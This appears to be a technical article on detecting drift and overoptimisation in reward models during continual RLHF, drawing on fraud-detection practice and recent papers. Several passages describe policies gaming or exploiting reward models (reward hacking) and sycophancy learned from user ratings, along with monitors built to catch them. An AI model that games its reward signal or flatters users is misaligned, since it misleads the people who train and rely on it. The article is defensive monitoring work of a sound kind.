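*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system that looks for abusive accounts that earlier defences have missed. A human reviewer has to examine many aspects of an account to label it, so the team had only 240,000 human labels for training. It also had over 30 million labels that were easier to get, from user reports, simple rules and the traces of known attacks. When reviewers checked a sample of these, 90–95% were right.

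In the first stage of training, a neural network used the rough labels to learn which patterns in more than 20,000 features per account indicated four kinds of abuse. Its last hidden layer condensed those features into 32 numbers. In the second stage, a much smaller model took the 32 numbers as input and learned from the careful human labels to separate abusive accounts from legitimate ones.

When each system was set so that 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, a network trained only on the cheap labels found 22% of the abusive accounts in the test set, and the two-stage system found 50%. AUC rose only from 0.89 to 0.90, so a team that watched only AUC would have missed most of the improvement. Xu and colleagues did not train a model on the same features with human labels alone, because they considered those labels too few for so many features. The experiment therefore shows how much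 the human labels added to the cheap ones, but not how much the cheap labels added to the human ones.

Facebook also has reviewers label 20,000 randomly chosen users every day. Because the selection doesn't depend on whether a user looks suspicious, the results estimate how much abuse all the defences together have missed. The average was 3.8% of accounts. With 20,000 labels, the sampling error in a daily figure of that size is only about a quarter of a percentage point either way.

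### User ratings and expert comparisons

RLHF also has fast and slow labels. A user can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down within seconds of reading an answer, but few users do, and those who do choose which answers to rate.

Users often choose which replies to rate for reasons that have little to do with quality. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's chat characters often gave no thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored wordy answers above useful questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, a bias the team connects with the sycophancy problem in ChatGPT. The share of positive ratings also varied between kinds of conversation, so a model could predict ratings by detecting romantic role-play, regardless of the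 reply's quality. The team kept these models out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate answers for supervised fine-tuning.

Even a simple average of user ratings can be far off. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated ratings for about 10,000 answers, 62.5% of which were good by GPT-4's scores. In some topics, the simulated users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when the answer was bad, and only 26% of all ratings were positive. Weighting by how often each topic drew ratings raised the estimate to 38%. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, the same weighting brought the estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true value. As with card fraud, weighting worked when selection did not depend on what the researchers wanted to measure.

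More ratings of the same kind would not help, because models of very different quality can produce the same counts. Suppose 62.5% of answers are good, and users rate 5% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones. In 10,000 answers, that gives about 313 positive ratings and 938 negative ones. A much worse model, with only 25% good answers and users who rate 12.5% of all answers, would produce the same counts. To tell the two apart, a lab needs outside information about who responds. Morandi and Viswanathan added rough assumptions about who responds and got within eight points of the true value, but their 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%, which is far too wide to detect a five-point decline.

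A lab can rely on the trend in ratings only while users' rating habits stay the same, because the bias is then constant and cancels out. In the example above, if a redesigned feedback button led users to rate 30% of bad answers instead of 25%, the positive share would fall from 25% to about 22% with no change in the model.

A lab can't treat a user's silence as a sign that an answer was good, the way a bank treats undisputed charges as genuine. An undisputed charge probably is genuine, because a cardholder has money to recover by disputing a fraudulent one. Silence after an answer is weak evidence either way. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a satisfied user who doesn't copy the answer.

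Expert comparisons avoid self-selection by users, but they are slow and expensive. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. A smaller contract may cost around $500,000. Labs must book weeks ahead for work in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They often discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, while they and the vendor are still agreeing on what good data look like. By the time the best batches arrive, the policy may have been trained further and may no longer give the answers that the experts compared.

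A lab can shorten this delay by paying raters to judge any answer at any time, while a bank has to wait for a cardholder to read a statement. Some labels will be late however much the lab pays, such as whether a piece of career advice was good, which nobody knows today.

Both kinds of label also cover only what the current policy writes. If the reward model chooses which of several answers to show, users never rate the ones it rejects, so their ratings can't reveal a mistaken rejection. A pipeline that discards cases likewise gets no labels for them, as the coding company Cursor found with invalid tool calls. Facebook handles this by sometimes leaving a random sample of flagged accounts alone until the abuse happens, but not for every kind of abuse, since these accounts can cause harm in the meantime. A lab can check rejected answers more safely by sending them to raters instead of showing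 them to users.

The bank's two-classifier design applies only in part to reward models. A policy in training moves towards high-scoring answers, so scoring errors on those answers do the most damage. Recent expert labels on them correspond to the investigators' labels, and could have too little influence if they were pooled with many old comparisons. But a bank needs only the top of its ranking, while reinforcement learning also uses the scores of poor answers. A reward model trained only on top answers might overrate an unfamiliar kind of bad answer, and the policy would then learn to write it. The low AUC of the classifier trained on investigators' labels should therefore be a greater concern for a lab than for a bank.

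Applying Facebook's two stages here would mean training first on user ratings and then on expert comparisons. This is riskier with ratings than with Facebook's cheap labels, because ratings share a few strong biases, such as a preference for flattery. The expert comparisons would have to be numerous and varied enough to undo these biases.

### A standing audit sample

Facebook's daily 20,000 accounts are an audit sample, a set of cases drawn at random and labelled carefully to measure accuracy without selection bias. A lab can keep an audit sample for its reward model too. Each week it can draw prompts at random from recent traffic, have the current policy write two answers to each, and ask trained raters to choose the better one. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the raters.

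Sampling has to happen before any filtering by score, length or rater agreement, because each filter would reintroduce selection bias. The sampled pairs must also stay out of the reward model's training data, or the test will measure memorization.

The raters' guidelines should stay fixed, so that a change in accuracy doesn't simply reflect a change in instructions. When new features force a revision, the lab can have raters label one week's sample under both versions and measure how much the revision alone changes accuracy.

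Even with fixed guidelines, raters may change. To detect this, the lab can mix in anchor pairs, which are prompts with two stored answers that it sends to raters repeatedly. The text never changes, and a reward model gives it the same scores until the next refresh, so a lasting shift in the labels must come from the raters. If accuracy on new pairs falls while the anchor labels hold steady, the likely cause is covariate shift from new prompts or changes in the policy's responses. If the anchor labels also move, some of the change is concept drift. Meta's records don't include this test.

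Anchors can also isolate a change in the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a system in which one language model judges another. The judge repeatedly scores the same items, whose human labels are also kept fixed, so any change in the gap between its scores and the labels comes from the judge. A lab can do the same after a refresh by scoring its anchors with the new reward model and comparing the scores with the original labels.

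The idea also works on a larger scale. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies people's votes on pairs of frozen models. To test whether a change in standards affects all models alike, it estimates the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that don't include a given model, then subtracts that change from the votes on the model's own pairs. Any remaining trend would mean that opinion of that model had changed differently from opinion of the others. A lab can make its anchors stricter by freezing the answers as well as the models.

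Raters are inconsistent even when nothing has drifted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same stored pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it shows that a lab can't treat every reversed anchor label as drift. Random reversals mostly cancel out, so a lab should look for movement in one direction, such as a steady fall in the share of raters who prefer the answer with emojis.

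A labeller's accuracy can change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for 18 of them, and some workers whose accuracy changed had passed their attention checks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that similar changes distort preference labels. Placing the anchors at random points in a session keeps fatigue from being mistaken for a long-term trend.

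A lab can't usually reconstruct anchors from old data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that widely used RLHF datasets seldom have the same person rate the same output twice. The lab has to plan repeat ratings and add new anchors as the policy changes, because anchors collected before the goblins appeared could not show that raters had grown tired of them.

### How many pairs to label

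Suppose a reward model normally agrees with raters on 75% of pairs, and the lab wants to know if this falls to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall of this size. The number of pairs it needs is

n = [(z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ = 0.75 and p₁ = 0.70. The values z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The top of the fraction is 0.712 + 0.386, or about 1.10. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 480 pairs. With a sample of that size, the lab would raise an alarm if accuracy came out below about 71.7%.

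This is a small expense beside the cost of training data: the periodic version of RLHF that Asghari and colleagues tested used 25,600 choices for each update. But 480 is the figure for a favourable case, and several things raise it:

- **An uncertain baseline.** The formula treats 75% as known exactly. If the lab estimates it from an earlier sample of the same size, it needs about 985 pairs in each.
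- **A smaller fall.** Catching a drop from 75% to 72.5% takes about 1,900 pairs.
- **Separate categories.** To watch coding, medical questions and role-play individually, the lab needs about 480 pairs for each.

Rater noise matters if the lab cares about agreement with what raters would choose on reflection. If every label has the same independent chance of being wrong, 68% agreement between two labels on the same pair implies a 20% error rate. At that rate, a fall in true agreement from 75% to 70% would appear as a fall from 65% to 62%, and detecting it would take about 1,580 pairs.

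Having three raters judge each pair and taking the majority would reduce this to about 850 pairs but require 2,550 labels. Under these assumptions, labeling more pairs once each is a more efficient way to detect a change. But real errors cluster on close pairs, and Nie and colleagues found single labels less informative than these assumptions imply. After training, their reward models gained about four to six points on pairs where three annotators agreed, but at most 2.4 points when the label came from one randomly chosen annotator. One compromise is to give every pair one label and a random subset three, which also lets the lab track how noisy its labels are.

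If a serious error affects one pair in 1,000, a random sample of 480 pairs still has only a 38% chance of containing an example. The lab can draw more of the pairs where it expects errors, such as those with unusually high-scoring answers. If it draws these pairs ten times as often as others, it gives each one a tenth of the weight when it estimates overall accuracy. Importance weighting is safe here because the lab sets the chance of selection itself and knows it exactly.

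## Drift detection statistics and what to compute them on

An audit sample gives a lab a few hundred labelled pairs a week, while the lab's models produce far more unlabelled prompts, answers and scores. Drift statistics compare recent data with older data. Some don't need labels, so a lab can compute them every hour. Others track the reward model's errors, so the lab can compute them only after raters have labelled the data.

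### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the ones behind their credit-scoring model. An engineer sorts a reference sample into bins, sorts the new values into the same bins, and compares the shares:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the old share of bin i and qᵢ is the new one. Both factors are positive when a bin grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the total. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) uses ten bins with equal shares and an alarm at 0.2, the standard setting in industry.

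Suppose a lab divides last month's reward scores into five bins, each with 20% of the answers, and the shares then change as follows:

| Score bin | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The PSI is about 0.135. A bank would probably want to know why its credit scores had moved this much. In RLHF, successful training produces exactly this shift because it reinforces answers that score well, but overoptimisation produces it too. The PSI also doesn't show the direction of the change. It would be the same if the new shares had been 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%.

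One can work out how soon training alone would set off the alarm. Take a policy that fully maximises the penalised reward. For a single prompt, with bins so narrow that all answers in a bin have the same score, the PSI between the reference model and this policy simplifies to

PSI = (new average score − old average score) / β

If β is 0.1, the average score has to rise by only 0.02 points for the PSI to reach 0.2. Real training stops short of this optimum, and pooling many prompts can lower the PSI, but a lab should expect an alarm from almost any successful run. The shift may still be unsafe. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models are poorly calibrated at high scores, which is where training pushes the answers.

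The population stability index (PSI) is easier to interpret when part of the system stays fixed. If neither the released policy nor the reward model has changed since last month, a shift in scores probably comes from the prompts. If the lab scores the same stored answers every day, any change in their scores before the next reward model refresh suggests a fault in the pipeline.

### Three other ways to compare samples

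The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. Let F(s) be the share of answers that score s or less. The test finds the score at which this share has changed most:

D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

In the example above, 40% of the old answers fell in the two lowest bins, compared with 25% of the new ones, so D is at least 0.15. With n scores in each sample, a D above about 1.36 · √(2/n) would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A gap of 0.15 is therefore significant with about 165 scores in each sample, and a gap of 0.002 is significant with a million. The KS test checks whether chance could explain a difference, while the PSI measures its size.

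Both work on one number at a time, and a prompt or an answer is not a number. Labs can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares two clouds of embeddings:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 · average k(old, new)

The function k, called a kernel, measures similarity. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical texts and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between two old answers, 0.62 between two new ones, and 0.55 between an old one and a new one. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To test whether chance could produce this value, the engineer mixes the two samples, splits them at random and recalculates MMD², repeating the process, say, 100 times. The result depends on σ, because a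 value that is too large makes all texts look alike and one that is too small makes even similar texts look unrelated.

The last method is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The engineer labels the old cases 0 and the new ones 1, trains on part of the data, and measures AUC on the rest. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't separate them. Singh sets the alarm threshold at 0.6. The engineer can also see what has changed by reading the answers that the classifier most confidently identifies as new. The classifier may learn trivial clues, such as this month's date or the model's new name, so the lab should remove these before training.

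### Statistics for a stream of errors

Data-stream researchers have developed other methods for when labels are available. Let x_t be 1 if the reward model disagrees with the rater on audited pair t, and 0 if it agrees. Suppose the model disagrees with the rater on 25% of the first 2,000 pairs and 30% of the pairs after that.

DDM, short for drift detection method, follows the average error rate p_t over all pairs so far and its standard error, s_t = √(p_t(1 − p_t)/t). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_t + s_t was lowest. It declares drift when

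p_t + s_t ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

and gives a warning at 2 · s_min. In the example, the warning would come after about 540 pairs at the new error rate and the declaration after about 1,500, if the errors arrived at exactly the average rate. DDM reacts slowly here because the 2,000 older pairs stay in the average.

The Page-Hinkley test, which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) traces to papers from 1954 and 1970, adds up how far each result lies above the running mean x̄:

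m_t = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ), for i from 1 to t

The test raises an alarm when the sum m_t exceeds its lowest value so far by more than λ. The small allowance δ makes the sum fall slowly when there is no drift. With δ = 0.02 and λ = 15, a sum that starts at its minimum would take about 640 pairs to set off the alarm. A lower λ gives faster detection but more false alarms.

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries cutting it into an older and a newer part. If their error rates differ by more than

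ε = √( ln(4n/α) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

it discards the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, and α sets the risk of a false alarm. ADWIN thus estimates how much of the past still resembles the present, which is why engineers also use it to trigger retraining. With α = 0.05, it needs about 5,500 pairs on each side of the change to confirm a rise of five percentage points. With only 2,000 older pairs, it would not normally confirm this rise however long the lab waited.

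These figures show how many labels such methods can use, but they don't rank the methods, because the settings carry different risks of a false alarm. At 480 audited pairs a week, collecting 5,500 would take more than eleven weeks. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, point out that ADWIN and Page-Hinkley take the model's errors as input and so assume that labels arrive almost at once. A lab could instead run them on disagreements between the reward model and a stronger AI judge, which are much cheaper to collect.

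### A test for repeated looks

An audit that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each week will probably raise one within a year. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) explains that guarantees for a test with a fixed sample size do not carry over to continuous monitoring. Sequential tests limit the risk of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the lab checks the results.

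Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build on one such test, the conformal martingale. It starts from n reference pairs collected while the model worked well. Each pair gets a strangeness value v. For a reward model, v could be the probability it gave to the answer that the rater rejected. A new pair's p-value is the share of pairs at least as strange:

p = (number with vᵢ > v_new + u · number with vᵢ = v_new) / (n + 1)

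The count includes the new pair, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If nothing has changed, the new pair is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the reward model has worsened, small p-values appear too often.

The test then bets on small p-values. It starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each pair by

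1 + ε(p − 0.5)

With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, so no betting strategy can expect a profit, and the chance that the money ever reaches c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. A lab that raises an alarm at 20 times the starting amount therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm. Nine p-values of 0.1 in a row would trigger the alarm. In practice, the method splits the money across several bets and can change them as results arrive.

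Prinster and colleagues contribute a version of the martingale test that adjusts for mild covariate shift by reweighting the reference pairs. They run a second martingale on the inputs alone. If the main test raises an alarm while the inputs look unchanged, they diagnose concept drift. If the inputs have shifted too far for the weights to correct, they diagnose extreme covariate shift. Because inputs in RLHF usually shift, a lab can look for concept drift between refreshes by running a martingale on fresh labels for anchor pairs, which stay fixed.

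Sequential tests need more data. *Evidence Before Expansion* (2026) reports that valid sequential methods took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to decide clear cases. On a borderline case, however, repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval led to an effectively random decision in 64% of runs, while the valid methods made no decision in 90–97% of runs.

### Seven streams a lab can watch

A statistic is only as useful as the data it follows. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to track score distributions, disagreement among verifiers, and answers with high rewards but weak independent support. A lab running continual RLHF can watch at least seven streams:

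| Stream | Suitable statistic | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PSI on topic shares, or a classifier on embeddings | New users or features have brought requests that the reward model's training data doesn't cover |
| Answer embeddings | MMD or a classifier, with prompts held fixed | The policy no longer writes like the models whose answers raters compared |
| Reward scores | PSI or KS | Training has worked, the policy is exploiting the reward model, or the mix of prompts has changed |
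| Disagreement among reward models | Share of pairs that they rank differently | Answers have moved to areas where the training data doesn't settle the score |
| Accuracy on audited pairs | Page-Hinkley or a conformal martingale | The reward model makes more mistakes, or the raters have changed |
| Agreement between raters | Share of repeated labels that match | Pairs have become closer, guidelines are unclear, or the workforce has changed |
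| Gap between the reward model and a stronger judge | Difference in how often each prefers the new policy | The policy may be exploiting the reward model, or the judge may have changed |

The choice of old data to compare against matters as much as the choice of statistic. A lab needs to compare this week's answers with both last week's and those in the reward model's training data. The weekly comparison catches sudden changes but can miss slow ones, because each week differs little from the one before. The comparison with training data shows how far the policy has moved beyond what the reward model learned from.

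Some monitoring streams can be interpreted only together. If audited accuracy falls and raters also agree with one another less often, the cause may be noisier labels rather than a change in the reward model. For example, if raters' independent labelling errors rose from 15% to 20%, agreement between raters would fall from 74.5% to 68%. Measured accuracy for a reward model that matches the correct choice on 75% of pairs would fall from 67.5% to 65%, even though the model had not changed.

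Rising disagreement among reward models is a useful early sign of drift because it can be measured without labels, though low disagreement doesn't rule out mistakes that the models share.

The gap between the reward model and a stronger judge comes closest to measuring overoptimisation directly. Their raw scores are on different scales, so a lab should compare their preferences instead. For each prompt, it can have both models choose between an answer from the current policy and one from an older policy. If the reward model prefers the current policy's answer 80% of the time and the judge prefers it 60% of the time, the gap is 20 points. If the gap keeps widening during training, the reward model is probably rewarding changes that the judge doesn't rate as improvements.

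*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives an example of a healthy record. Its experiments used tasks with an answer key, so the researchers could compare the average reward with the policy's true accuracy on all 25,600 answers in each run. The average for the paper's own reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy over 100 training steps, even as the policy changed. Most chat prompts have no answer key, so a judge has to stand in for one.

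Judges also make mistakes. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests how well language models spot reward hacking, and AUC on its open-ended tasks ranged from 0.817 to 0.962. The four strongest models did worse on two sources of data, and *RH-Detect* concludes that long tasks with tools need the most work.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, offer a way to use a fallible judge without having to trust it. The judge labels a large sample, and raters label a small random one that the judge labels too. In its simplest form, the estimate of the reward model's error rate is

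error = J_large + (H_small − J_small)

where J is the share of pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the judge, and H is the share on which it disagrees with the raters. Say that it disagrees with the judge on 24% of 20,000 pairs. On 480 audited pairs, it disagrees with the judge on 21% and with the raters on 27%. The judge has missed six points of error, so the estimate is 24 + 6 = 30%.

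The method turns these estimates into a confidence sequence, which gives bounds that stay valid however often the lab checks them. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on the average error since launch exceeds the upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance that the lab chooses. The guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on the judge's quality, though a poor judge makes the bounds wider. Because the average covers the whole period since launch, the method, like DDM, would be slow to detect a sudden failure after a good year.

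### A detector built for reward models

Most of these tools work for any classifier. *InfoRM* (2024) introduces one specifically for overoptimisation, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). It relies on a reward model, also called InfoRM, that compresses each answer into a short vector (128 numbers in the best version) before scoring it. Training rewards the vector for predicting the raters' choice and penalises it for carrying other information about the answer, a technique known as an information bottleneck. The researchers found that the vectors for overoptimised answers lie far from the rest.

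To compute the index, a lab runs the current policy's answers through InfoRM and groups the resulting points into clusters. For each cluster Cᵢ, it measures the distance dᵢ from the centre to the nearest answer by the model as it was before RLHF. The index weights these distances by the number of answers in each cluster:

CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

On prompts from an Anthropic helpfulness dataset, the CSI of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. A policy trained with InfoRM kept a much lower CSI. Across 16 datasets, sudden jumps in CSI coincided with the appearance of outlying answers. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model never trained on InfoRM's scores, so a lab could keep its existing reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor.

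The paper also proposes stopping training automatically when the latest change in CSI is more than ten times the average of earlier changes. This rule would catch the jump at step 600 but miss a steady climb.

The evidence for the index consists mainly of plots. GPT-4 decided which answers counted as overoptimised, using guidelines that listed excessive caution, departures from the user's request, and repetitive text. These guidelines might not cover a subtle factual error. The researchers don't report how many bad answers the index misses or how often it raises a false alarm. The index also grows with the number of answers, so a lab must always use the same number. The published code treats all answers that belong to no cluster as one group, so isolated answers on opposite sides of the space could average out to a centre that looks normal.

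The same team's successor avoids both problems. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure each answer separately. If s is the answer's vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the vectors from before RLHF, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This distance gives more weight to directions in which the earlier answers varied little. If those answers are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. The new index, MOP, is the share of answers for which this probability is below 0.01. Unlike CSI, MOP has a natural baseline, since about 1% of answers from the original model should meet this criterion.

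The team tested the approach on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 15 datasets. For policies trained with an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In GPT-4's comparisons, these policies also got worse in the later stages. Euclidean and cosine distance separated the bad answers much less well.

Neither index works on the internal vectors of an ordinary reward model, because outliers there do not reliably correspond to bad answers. A lab that uses either index must therefore also train and maintain InfoRM. Miao and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during training, which improved their policies. But a policy trained to keep this distance small will have a low MOP whether or not its answers are good, so a lab that adopts the penalty needs another warning metric.

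Both indices compare the policy with the model before RLHF, so after several rounds of continual RLHF, a good answer may look unusual just because the policy has improved. Updating the reference model would fix this, but if the new reference model had already learned an exploit, the exploit would look normal.

Labs can also test the reward model for weaknesses directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled changes to the policy's answers during training to check whether irrelevant features affect the reward model's scores. If adding sentences with no content raises the score, for example, the lab has found a weakness without waiting for outliers.

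### Monitoring fraud models before labels arrive

Fraud teams have tried label-free monitoring on a much larger scale. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro built a monitor called SAMM at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. It checks a fraud model's scores for changes that develop over hours or days, while the true labels may take weeks to arrive.

SAMM compares two windows of transactions. The recent one, T, contains about half a day's worth and the reference window, R, the three days' worth before it. For each new transaction, it calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two histograms of scores:

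JSD(T, R) = ½ · KL(T ‖ M) + ½ · KL(R ‖ M)

where M is the average of the two histograms. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the histograms match and 1 if they don't overlap at all. An alarm goes off when it exceeds the 95th percentile of its own past values, which SAMM estimates without storing them all.

After an alarm, the monitor identifies the transactions that may have caused it. It removes features that simply track time, then trains a classifier on the remaining features and the score to tell the transactions in T from those in R. It lists the 100 transactions that most clearly belong to T. As a check, it deletes the top transactions from T and recalculates the divergence. If they caused the alarm, the divergence should fall faster than when transactions are deleted at random. For a language model, the same report would list the answers most typical of the new score distribution,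 and an engineer could read them to see whether training had improved the policy's reasoning or taught it a new trick for scoring well.

Feedzai tested SAMM on five datasets with more than 22 million transactions, each covering about seven months. Three came from regions served by a transport company and two from an online retailer. Nobody had recorded which past alarms would have been correct, so the team asked data scientists who worked with the data to rate 100 reports. Of these, 52 came from alarms and 48 from periods when the divergence was close to zero.

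The data scientists were more confident that the real alarms were genuine (p = 0.037), but overall they did not see significantly clearer patterns in those reports (p = 0.22). After they saw the plot of the deletion check, the difference in confidence became much larger (p = 0.00006). This last result is weaker evidence because the plot shows the divergence itself, which was high for every alarm and close to zero for every quiet period, so it partly revealed which reports came from alarms.

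Experts in the study found the alarms more credible than reports from quiet periods, but the study doesn't show how many fraud attacks SAMM missed or whether anyone responded to a real attack sooner. Pinto and colleagues still considered the results good enough to plan SAMM's release in the next version of Feedzai's product. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025) apply statistical process control, a method from factory quality checks, to the same problem. They report that it detects drift more reliably than earlier methods when computing power is limited.

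SAMM did worse on the retailer's data, where the data scientists could not reliably tell its alarms from quiet periods without the deletion plot. The team had lowered the threshold to the 85th percentile for this data because it expected more unusual events, and it suspects that this caused many false alarms. It attributes the problem to the launch of a new fraud model partway through one of the datasets. The launch pushed the divergence above 0.01 and changed its normal level afterwards, so no single threshold worked both before and after it.

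A lab would have this problem after every refresh and during every training run. After a refresh, the lab can simply rescore the stored answers in R with the new reward model, so that both windows use the same scale. The shift in the five-bin PSI example corresponds to a divergence of about 0.024.

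## False alarms, missed drift and drift that does no harm

A drift alarm means that a statistic has crossed a threshold. This can happen by chance, or because the data changed without making the reward model less accurate. The reward model can also get worse without setting off any alarm. Nobody knew which of Feedzai's alarms were correct, so a better way to count false alarms is a simulation in which the researcher decides whether anything changes.

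### Thirty days without drift

Singh ran five drift detectors on the Adult Income dataset, about 30,000 census records with 14 features such as age and occupation. One of the detectors was least-squares density difference (LSDD), which directly estimates the difference between two probability distributions. In one experiment, each day for 30 days, the detectors compared a random batch of records with the dataset it came from. There was no drift, so every alarm was false. In another, Singh gradually raised the ages in the new batches over ten days, by a total of 5 to 20 years.

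The table shows averages over five runs. The last two columns give the share of drift days on which each detector raised an alarm, with batches of 200.

| Detector | False-alarm days, batches of 50 | Batches of 150 | Batches of 200 | Drift days detected, ages raised by 5 years | By 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
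| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With batches of 50, the PSI raised a false alarm every day. Its false alarms disappeared completely only at batches of 300 or more. Small batches raise the PSI even when nothing has changed, because the share of cases in each bin varies by chance. With B bins, n new cases and m reference cases, its expected value without drift is approximately

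PSI ≈ (B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

For Singh's ten bins and batches of 50, this gives 0.18, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. With 14 features to check, at least one will almost certainly cross the threshold each day.

The formula does not explain the counts for larger batches. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, note that n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom when the reference shares are fixed. If Singh's 14 features were independent, that distribution would give about 7 alarm days with batches of 100, 0.2 with batches of 150 and none with batches of 200, but Singh counted 29, 12.2 and 1.6.

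Rare values may account for the difference. The PSI becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the samples (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). Software can avoid this by replacing the zero with a tiny share, such as 0.01%. A category that holds 2% of the reference records and none of the batch would then add about 0.105 to the PSI, so two such gaps would set off the alarm. A batch of 100 records would miss a 2% category about 13% of the time. Singh doesn't report which features caused the alarms, so this is only a guess, but the census data contain many rare values, such as countries of birth. A lab that monitors prompts by topic or language has the same problem and should merge rare categories before calculating the PSI.

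Singh's results for the Bonferroni correction are unreliable. The correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for 14 features it should be 0.05/14, or 0.0036, but Singh gives 0.007. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, yet the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it at every batch size. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm each day should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. The supposedly uncorrected KS test averaged about 0.2, which is what a daily risk of 0.7% would produce. Both sets of results may therefore come from the stricter threshold. Singh also used a library from the software company Seldon, whose KS detector applies a Bonferroni correction by default. The PSI had no correction for checking 14 features, so the comparison favours the other detectors.

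MMD missed the drift even when Singh raised everyone's age by 20 years. Singh attributes this to the default kernel settings. The listed preprocessing steps also don't include putting the features on a common scale, and one column, a census weight, has values in the hundreds of thousands. Next to differences that large, 20 years hardly affects the distance between two records.

Embeddings don't mix units in this way, but MMD can still miss a change that affects few answers. If a fraction ε of answers acquires a new habit and the rest stay the same, then

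MMD²(old, new) = ε² · MMD²(old, answers with the habit)

A habit in 1% of answers produces one ten-thousandth of the MMD² that it would produce if every answer had it. A lab that relied on MMD² to detect drift might not notice a habit such as referring to goblins until it was common.

### Drift without harm

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) screened several datasets for a comparison of retraining schedules. One was the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset, which has 428 features and 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Dasari split it at the midpoint in time and compared the two halves with KS tests. At a significance level of 0.001, 190 features had shifted, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. But the shift did not consistently make a classifier less accurate, so Dasari rejected the dataset.

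The same shift might have harmed a model that relied more on the shifted features than Dasari's linear classifier did. The loss of accuracy was also "absent or inconsistent" across splits, so the shift may have done harm in some periods.

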